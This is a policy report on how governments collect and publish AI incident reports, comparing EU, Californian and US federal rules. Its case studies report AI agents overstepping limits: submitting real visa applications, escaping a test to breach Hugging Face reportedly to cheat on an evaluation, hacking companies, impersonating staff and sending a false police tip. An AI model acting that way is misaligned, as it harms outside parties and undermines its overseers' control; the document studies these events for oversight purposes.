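# How governments report AI incidents after deployment, and how others use the findings

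## What government reporting of AI incidents is and who is meant to use it

In government reporting of AI incidents, public bodies collect accounts of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, and publish some of what they learn. The accounts are meant to come mainly from the companies that build or run the systems. A wider group is expected to use the results, including hospitals, software firms, insurers, researchers, journalists and charities. These are decentralised actors, meaning that each decides for itself which risks to deal with first, so a government that wants to influence them without giving orders has to do it through what it publishes. Aviation and medicine have long had such reporting systems, but AI mostly has not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union,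 that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

A case from 2026 shows the route a report can take. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, and within days a White House task force had put an official in charge of designing a process for such reports. The next day the federal bodies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity published ten voluntary practices, NIST,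 NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (A document of that kind presumably took longer than a week to write, so the visa case can hardly be its only cause.)

The last step is for a reader to act on what was published. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to fill in insurance forms. The first of the ten practices, on technical controls, includes advice to limit an agent's network access, where possible, to a strict list of permitted destinations. The hospital's security staff read this, realise that their agent can reach the whole internet, and prioritise the fix over their other work planned for the quarter. This example is hypothetical, while the earlier steps are on record. The value of publishing depends on how often readers act on what they read.

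### Harm, near harm and hazard

Broadly defined, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The founders of the AI Incident Database, a public archive run outside government, considered several other words in 2018, when the archive was still a spreadsheet. Their slides for a federal workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain that they rejected "accident" and "malfunction" because those words exclude intentional harm, and "hazard" and "threat" because those words do not describe events.

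Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. Its definition, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database counts both harm and near harm as incidents. For near harm, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and that something independent of the system stopped it. For example,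 a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

The two schemes classify the same events differently. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster, the database counts the event as an incident, while the OECD would classify it as a hazard. However, the OECD includes psychological harm under health, so it might classify the event as an incident if the customer was badly shaken. The robot that shuts itself down could count as an OECD hazard but is usually left out of the database. This omission matters to some readers, such as manufacturers who might want to copy a safeguard that worked. Because the schemes differ, readers also can't compare totals from the two sources to identify a trend.

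Laws define incidents more narrowly, mostly as harm that has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The October guidance goes some way towards one by defining control incidents and control near-misses. A control incident is significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it, whether or not it affects any outsider. The visa applications look like a control incident but probably not an incident in the OECD's sense, since the department processed nothing and nobody seems to have been hurt.

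Post-deployment monitoring is the gathering of information on how AI systems are integrated, used and misused after release, and on their effects. The visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, both came from tests. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the Hugging Face test as an OpenAI security evaluation with too few safeguards to keep the models away from another company's systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. A strict reading of "post-deployment" would exclude all of these incidents, although the websites and companies affected were real. For someone deciding on precautions, whether a system reached the outside world matters more than whether it was already on sale. The OECD's definition already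 includes harm from development, and the federal agencies count control incidents during development, evaluation or use.

### The argument for linking the information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) makes the fullest case for government involvement. It argues that testing before release cannot cover every risk, because risk depends on what people do with a system and what other tools they connect to it. It therefore recommends that governments gather three kinds of information after release. Integration information covers which applications run on which models and which industries adopt them; the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use by businesses is an example. Usage information covers what happens inside an application and comes from activity logs, user feedback or field tests. Incident and impact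 information covers adverse events, near misses and slower effects on society, such as changes in employment.

Their example of software that screens job applications, extended here, shows why each kind of information is weak by itself. Integration data might show that hundreds of employers use tools built on one model, and therefore where harm would occur if the model discriminates, but not whether it does. Usage logs record how the tool ranked candidates, but not what happened to the people it ranked low. A complaint from one rejected applicant documents a harm, but it could be one case in ten or one in a million, because the complaint doesn't include the denominator, the total amount of use needed to calculate a rate. With all three, an analyst could estimate how common the harm is and identify which employers should check their own tools. Stein and colleagues call this kind of monitoring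 "interconnected", and they also want the information to be connected to a specific step that reduces the risk.

Governments are useful for collecting information about AI incidents partly because that information is spread across companies. Duolingo, the language-learning firm, built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives its users' data, and the company hosting the model also processes that data, under an expectation of privacy. A government can require each company to report, act as a neutral party for those that report voluntarily, and pay for the follow-up. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed a smaller role, in which governments would measure AI systems continuously but work with what any ordinary customer could see. Stein and colleagues want figures from inside the companies, such as how heavily each sector uses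 a model. Those figures would still be incomplete, because anyone can run an openly released model on private hardware, with no hosting company to report its use.

Stein and colleagues cite precedents from other industries. They report that accident monitoring and investigation cut transport deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. They leave it to future research to determine which approaches work for AI.

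Privacy comes first because people type personal details into AI systems and expect them to stay there. Monitoring therefore needs either consent or techniques that remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, suggests that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to cover many cases. This protects people's privacy, but readers may need the narrative to understand how the failure happened.

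The second difficulty is cost and independence. Industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right, while independent monitors need both money and access. The third is misuse, since an account of how someone used an AI system for fraud can help others do the same. The fourth is commercial sensitivity. Figures on which sectors use which product would show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Stein and colleagues think limited publication may promote useful competition, and they warn that governments offering full confidentiality have ended up with conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Privacy, misuse and commercial sensitivity all give a government reasons not to publish what it has already collected.

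### Where a published finding enters

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of what readers are supposed to do with a finding. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper argues that adaptation matters because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper, which makes controlling every developer less feasible and leaves the rest of society to adjust. Society can do so at different points. Against AI-written phishing emails, for instance, a company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less.

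Society adapts to AI risks in a three-step cycle. It identifies and assesses the risks, does the same for possible responses, then implements the appropriate ones and measures whether they work. Incident information helps with the first step, where people use it to recognise harms as they occur. For example, a hospital can learn from a published finding when and how a risk it had only imagined actually occurred. Incident information can also help at the end of the third step, when later findings show whether the harm has become rarer. This measurement starts the next cycle.

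According to Bernardi and colleagues, acting on a risk takes more than information. It also takes shared awareness across government, business, research and the public; institutions with the money and skill to act; and sometimes coordination between countries. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades after people widely understood the danger. Publication can supply the awareness, but a small clinic with no security staff would still be unable to act on it.

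The 2026 incidents include one partial example of the cycle working. Matias and Zhang report that after the OpenAI evaluation became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, which shows a change in what companies looked for. But these companies were close peers of OpenAI and had strong reasons to pay attention, and OpenAI itself published a report on the break-in, so the example is weak evidence of how a hospital would respond to a government agency.

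### Whether companies and civil society can manage alone

A rival view is that AI incident reporting does not need a government. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that "markets build the safety record first, and regulation codifies what works." He cites Lloyd's Register, which insurers funded to find out which ships would sink, and Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. His recent example is Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm that gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published candid accounts without being asked to by a regulator.

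Voluntary reporting has a good deal in its favour. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) observes that voluntary initiatives already do most AI incident reporting. Civil society can also get companies to change their products. Whittlestone and Clark recount that in 2018 the Gender Shades researchers showed that commercial facial analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. Legal duties to report have not clearly worked better so far. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

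One problem with this view is that outsiders lack much of the data. They could test facial analysis systems by feeding them photographs, but they cannot use such tests to find out how often a chatbot's advice has injured someone. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. The OECD's monitor relies on news articles, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges probably capture only a subset of events. Wei and Heim find that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The AI companies have an agreement to share threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of its use as unclear,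 and information shared only among the companies does not reach outsiders such as hospitals.

Neely attributes Trajectory Labs' openness to the certainty that Epoch, which knew it had been the target, would publish. A job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it, so there is no second party to report the incident. Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents when the choice was theirs. Google told the public about the Gemini break-ins nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. By default, governments see no more of these incidents than anyone else, but they have the power to demand information about them.

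### Learning and accountability

What a government should demand depends on how it plans to use the reports. Wei and Heim separate two goals: learning from past incidents to prevent future ones, and holding someone accountable for harm already done, through penalties or compulsory corrections. One system can serve both in theory, but after reviewing nine safety-critical industries, they concluded that such systems are rare in practice because the goals require conflicting designs. For example, a voluntary channel gets few candid reports if the agency receiving them can also issue fines. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, such as a confidential one for industry staff and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

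Hoefer describes the tension from the company's side. A frank report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers need that information, but it would also help a plaintiff. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Researchers can use those dates to measure how well monitoring works, but a lawyer could also use them as evidence against the company.

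European aviation law suggests that the conflict between requiring reports and protecting reporters is manageable. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects reporters from punishment, and requires that identities be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as proof that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter. But removing identities makes reports less useful to some readers. A safety engineer can often learn from a report that omits the company's name, while a customer choosing between two suppliers most needs that name.

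Collecting reports does not commit a government to publishing any. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' arrangements, accordingly tests separately for an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information or notifying the public, and published official records of specific incidents. When a government does publish, the finding usually takes one of these forms:

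- a record of an individual incident, which others can search and count for themselves
- a priority list of the faults to fix first
- an investigation report that reconstructs one event and its causes, often with recommendations
- a disclosure that names companies, so that customers and the press can compare them
- a summary assessment of patterns across many incidents, typically without identifying any one of them

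## Which AI incidents governments hear about

Governments can publish only what they have learned, and most information about AI incidents originates inside companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two ways to pass it on. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public body that a qualifying incident has occurred. A company has no duty to report an incident that doesn't qualify, even if a hospital or an insurer might want to know about it.

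The main rules in Europe and the United States are these:

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities |
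| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA |

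### Europe's two duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report the other listed harms.

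A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In draft guidelines on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says that the Act does not define a plain "incident" and imposes no duty to report one. The malfunction behind a reportable incident can still be ordinary. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists the draft's examples, including misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy and downtime. If a screening tool began to misread foreign qualifications, the error would therefore be reportable if it led to unlawful discrimination.

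Only part of this seems to apply today. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 73 was due to start the same month, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and Mätzler does not mention them among the parts of the Act that took effect in August. Article 73 probably binds nobody yet. The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until 7 November 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). That same week it issued a reporting template for general-purpose models, which MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) describes as an aid to consistent reporting.

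A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of what Article 55 leaves vague. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that companies that sign the Code agree to track, document, report and correct serious incidents across a model's life cycle, including before release. The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that the Code refers to near misses in three places. For example, a company must reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. But the company uses near misses only for its own assessment and must report only the serious incidents.

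### The United States and Asia

California's SB 53 has been law since September 2025. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that it counts as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly glosses in its analysis of the bill as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
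- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

Only the deception category can cover an event in which nobody has been harmed yet. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through a mechanism that the California Legislature told the Office of Emergency Services to set up. Their reports could matter when a developer misses or plays down an incident, but the incident has to meet the same definition.

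New York and Illinois chose a shorter deadline than California's but kept its definition almost unchanged. New York's legislators had first considered a narrower definition, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as tied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to $1 billion in damage. The final definition includes deception that has caused no harm.

The federal practices cover the widest range of events but have no legal force. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Control incidents include hacking, unauthorised financial transactions, unapproved contact with outsiders and the misuse of physical machinery. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting, because the agent was then following the attacker's instructions. The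 White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of its test environment.

In Asia, China has the older mandate, one of the two that Wei and Heim counted in 2025. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This requirement applies to the content a model generates, so it would not clearly cover an agent that broke into a foreign company. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk management to the science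 ministry. These submissions are closer to regular accounts of precautions than to reports of each incident.

### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of the test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the breach that month. The breach is a good test of the definitions because it was plainly serious, but no injuries have been reported.

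The breach fits the federal definition of a control incident most easily, because the models took significant actions that nobody had told them to take, and those actions defeated the limits OpenAI had set. But the federal agencies published the definition three months after the breach, and following it is optional. The OECD's definition of an AI incident would probably also cover the breach, if a compromised computer system counts as harm to property, but it also creates no duty to report.

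California did have a reporting duty in force, but the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording helps explain why. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. The deception category comes closest, since the models got around OpenAI's controls, but it applies only if they deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI might also invoke the exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception, although a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of these.

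Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, blames the narrowing of his original proposal, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and later signed SB 53, which covers less. The laws in New York and Illinois would probably lead to the same outcome as California's if a similar breach happened in 2027, because their 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's allegation that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A subpoena can get far more information than a reporting form, but only once officials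 know that there is something to ask about. California's officials knew because OpenAI had made the breach public.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. They add that non-binding Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Herbosch concludes that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

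A further objection is that the breach began in a test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, an escape from a test would be exempt however much harm it caused. The Code of Practice does cover the period before release, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. The Commission could therefore argue from what OpenAI promised, but that is a weaker argument than one based on what the law requires.

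OpenAI's other incidents suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and they alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Nor did it file a report on a German-language website that its agents had turned into a makeshift discussion forum. (Hennis takes the website to be the subject of OpenAI's filing, but Euractiv, which had a Commission spokesperson's confirmation on RubyGems, says that the filing was about Hugging Face.)

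A company unsure of its duty to report has reasons to stay quiet. One is that a report could look like an admission of fault, so the Code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing" (quoted by Hennis). The regulator can still ask what went wrong. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether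 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

This is weak evidence that a report to Brussels invites an investigation, though other developers could draw that conclusion. The breach was public anyway, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided questions by staying silent. The temptation to stay silent is greater when nobody outside the company has noticed the incident. Hennis notes that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission cannot easily punish a failure to report an incident it has never heard of.

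### The delays before anyone can act

The time between an incident and its publication has three parts: how long the company takes to detect the incident, how long it then takes to notify someone, and how long the company or the government then takes to publish. The remedy for a long delay depends on which part it occurs in, so a single figure for "late reporting" is not very informative.

Most of the delay in disclosing the false tip to the Philadelphia police came before Anthropic knew what its model had done. By the dates in Hoefer's account, the company took about two months, from July to late September 2026, to detect the tip. Notification took perhaps another week or two, and publication followed in October. The police objected to the delay as a whole. The visa applications took longer to become public, since the model filed the first of them in May, five months before the October disclosures.

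Legal deadlines generally limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days from discovery. If the law had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline, and the police would still have had a false tip on file all summer. Such a deadline gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and it might even discourage looking, since no deadline applies to an incident the company hasn't discovered.

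AI incidents are hard to detect, even for companies that try. Developers use automated classifiers to screen their models' inputs and outputs, and run slower checks over stored logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were commercial services, whose customers would notice a failure and complain. When an agent submits a form to a government website, there may be nobody who notices. The federal practices therefore call for companies to check that their monitors work and to give outsiders a way to report what an agent has done to them. The RubyGems incident shows why outsiders matter, since independent researchers revealed it about four months after it happened.

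OpenAI, by contrast, had already detected the incident involving the health statistics portal when it delayed telling Australia for a month. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A short deadline would help here, as long as the recipient accepts an incomplete first report and lets the company correct it later.

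None of these deadlines sets how soon a government must publish what it receives, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

### How wide the duty should be

Narrow reporting triggers have so far captured very few incidents. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout has clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws. Yet the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An official who relied on mandatory reports under SB 53 might not have heard of any of them.

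Near misses are the events most often proposed for inclusion in incident collections. Hoefer argues that they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. Near misses are also evidence of which safeguards work. A hospital deciding whether to buy a monitored gateway between its AI agent and the internet would want to know how often such gateways have stopped an agent elsewhere, but a collection limited to incidents that caused harm would leave those cases out.

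Incident reporting also has a gap around internal use. Developers run their most capable models internally before selling them, and several of the 2026 incidents began during this stage. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. But these assessments are forecasts, so a developer could file a reassuring one in the same quarter as a breakout too small to count as a critical safety incident.

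*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, defines incidents without listing harms. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, setting out claims about why the system is safe to release. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. If a developer had claimed that its models could not leave their test environment, an escape would be an incident even if it injured no one. But the developer writes the claims, and few events would count as incidents if the claims were vague. The case is also due only before public deployment, so an escape during earlier testing might happen before there was any claim to weaken.

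Wide triggers have drawbacks. Apollo Research compares the problem to one faced by a company's cybersecurity team. If the team defines an incident too narrowly, it misses attacks, and if it defines one too widely, it spends its time on events that don't matter. If the definition is too complicated, attackers gain time while the team decides whether an event counts. A government agency would face the same problem with less knowledge of the systems involved. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors already produce many alerts that people must check by hand. They also note that nobody has settled whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The 20 visa applications could be a single report or 20, and an agency that received 20 might mistake them for a trend.

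Another objection is that requiring developers to monitor for incidents could hurt competition. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Monitoring would shorten the time it takes to detect an incident, which reporting deadlines don't affect. It would also be expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who doubts that smaller competitors could absorb such costs as easily. OpenAI's support therefore suggests that a large developer can comply with the rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule is cheap or fair.

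Noise is less of a concern for completed breakouts than for near misses. A few dozen breakouts a year is a small caseload for a state agency, and each one matters to somebody outside the company. Nobody knows how many near misses there are, and counting every blocked attempt by every agent could produce a great many. It seems sensible to require a prompt individual report when an agent reaches an outside system, and a periodic summary of near misses. The EU's Code already has companies track more than they report. The federal practices ask organisations to score the severity of their own incidents, but leave further work on severity scores for later. A shared scale would let an agency set a cut-off that means the same thing at every company.

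California is moving towards a wider reporting duty. On 18 November 2026, two days after the attorney general's lawsuit, the governor's office released recommendations to expand safety incident reporting. A state agency had prepared them with outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53. The recommendations also include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Either approach could include more reporting. California's proposals are only recommendations for now, and a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would still fall below the state's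 reporting threshold.

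## What governments may publish and what they withhold

When an incident meets California's definition, the developer reports it to the Office of Emergency Services. Journalists, insurers and other outsiders have no right to a copy of that report and get an annual report instead. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are warnings from developers' own employees and assessments of the risk from internal use. The Office's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accordingly offers developers and the public a confidential way to report.

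### California's annual report

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The section of SB 53 that requires the report doesn't mention posting it online, but California keeps a public register of the reports its agencies must file. The entry for this one, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a web link and lists due dates up to 2038. In August 2026, four months before the first deadline, it showed nothing filed.

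The Office has to leave out any information that would compromise:

- a frontier developer's trade secrets
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

It must also omit anything that another state or federal law prohibits it from disclosing.

These exclusions are stricter than the rule for sharing reports within government. The Office and the attorney general may send individual reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" much the same risks, but they can still send a report if they decide that the recipient's need outweighs them. The annual report allows no such balancing. It must leave out any detail that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, even if thousands of the developer's customers could use that detail to protect themselves. How much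 this excludes will depend on how the Office interprets "compromise", since describing a flaw that the developer fixed nine months earlier arguably wouldn't compromise its cybersecurity.

The reporting form also limits what the annual report can include. The form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. With only those answers, the Office could publish how many incidents met each part of the definition and how many involved internal use. It could not tell a hospital which safeguard failed unless the developer had mentioned it. These questions are the legal minimum, so the Office could ask for more.

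The Office's annual report may leave out incidents reported by the public. It covers only incidents the Office has reviewed, and the Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else. If independent researchers report an incident that the developer denies, as happened in the press with RubyGems, they have no assurance that it will appear in the annual report, even as a number.

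The law's purpose explains some of this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and treats how to sort incident information as a decision California still has to make. Confidential evidence can still inform policy because legislators may receive the individual reports, but a hospital or an insurer has only the annual summary.

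### Why removing names does little when there are few companies

Anonymity works well in aviation. NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation staff, removes identifying details, and publishes the accounts in a searchable public database. A report of a misheard altitude instruction near a large airport could have come from any of thousands of pilots.

There are only a few frontier developers. Suppose SB 53 applied to five, and newspapers had already covered an incident in which a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring. If the annual report then counted one deception incident, informed readers would know which company had reported it. They would also learn that the other four had reported none, and those four might tell their customers so.

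A count of two would reveal that the press had missed an incident. The developers could work out more than other readers, because each knows what it filed. A developer that had filed nothing could rule itself out, leaving four candidates.

Statistical agencies commonly deal with this problem by hiding small counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, withholds counts below ten for small areas in its public death statistics. SB 53 doesn't set a number. Here is what would happen in an invented year with nine incidents if the Office hid every category with fewer than five:

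| Part of the definition | Incidents | What readers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, with death or injury | 2 | Hidden |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | Hidden |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | 3 | Hidden |
| Deception of the developer | 4 | Hidden |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

Even in a year with nine critical safety incidents, which would be alarming, the report would contain almost nothing but the total. Larger counts would only partly solve this. If only one category fell below five and was withheld, a reader could calculate it by subtracting the others from the total, so the Office would have to withhold a second category as well.

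The first report could give a total of zero, because no breakout has clearly met the state laws' threshold. That would identify nobody, but readers who don't know how narrow the definition is might take it as good news, even though agents reached a visa system, a police department and a health statistics portal that year.

Pooling several years would raise the counts, but readers would have to wait longer for them. Pooling with New York and Illinois would raise them less than one might expect, because the same few developers would probably report the same incidents to all three states. A wider reporting duty would raise them more. If developers also had to report near misses, the numbers might be large enough to publish by category. A narrow reporting duty therefore limits what the state can publish as well as what it learns.

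The Office could also describe a type of failure without saying how often it happened. For example, it could write that "an agent under test used an outside website in a way its developer had not authorised", which fits several of the 2026 incidents at more than one company. That description is more useful to a hospital's security staff than a table with figures withheld.

### The European Union, other states and Congress

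The EU does not require publication of even an annual total of AI incidents. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain while applying the Act confidential, with particular protection for trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Article 55 extends this to information submitted by providers of the most powerful models. Neither article requires the AI Office to publish information about incidents.

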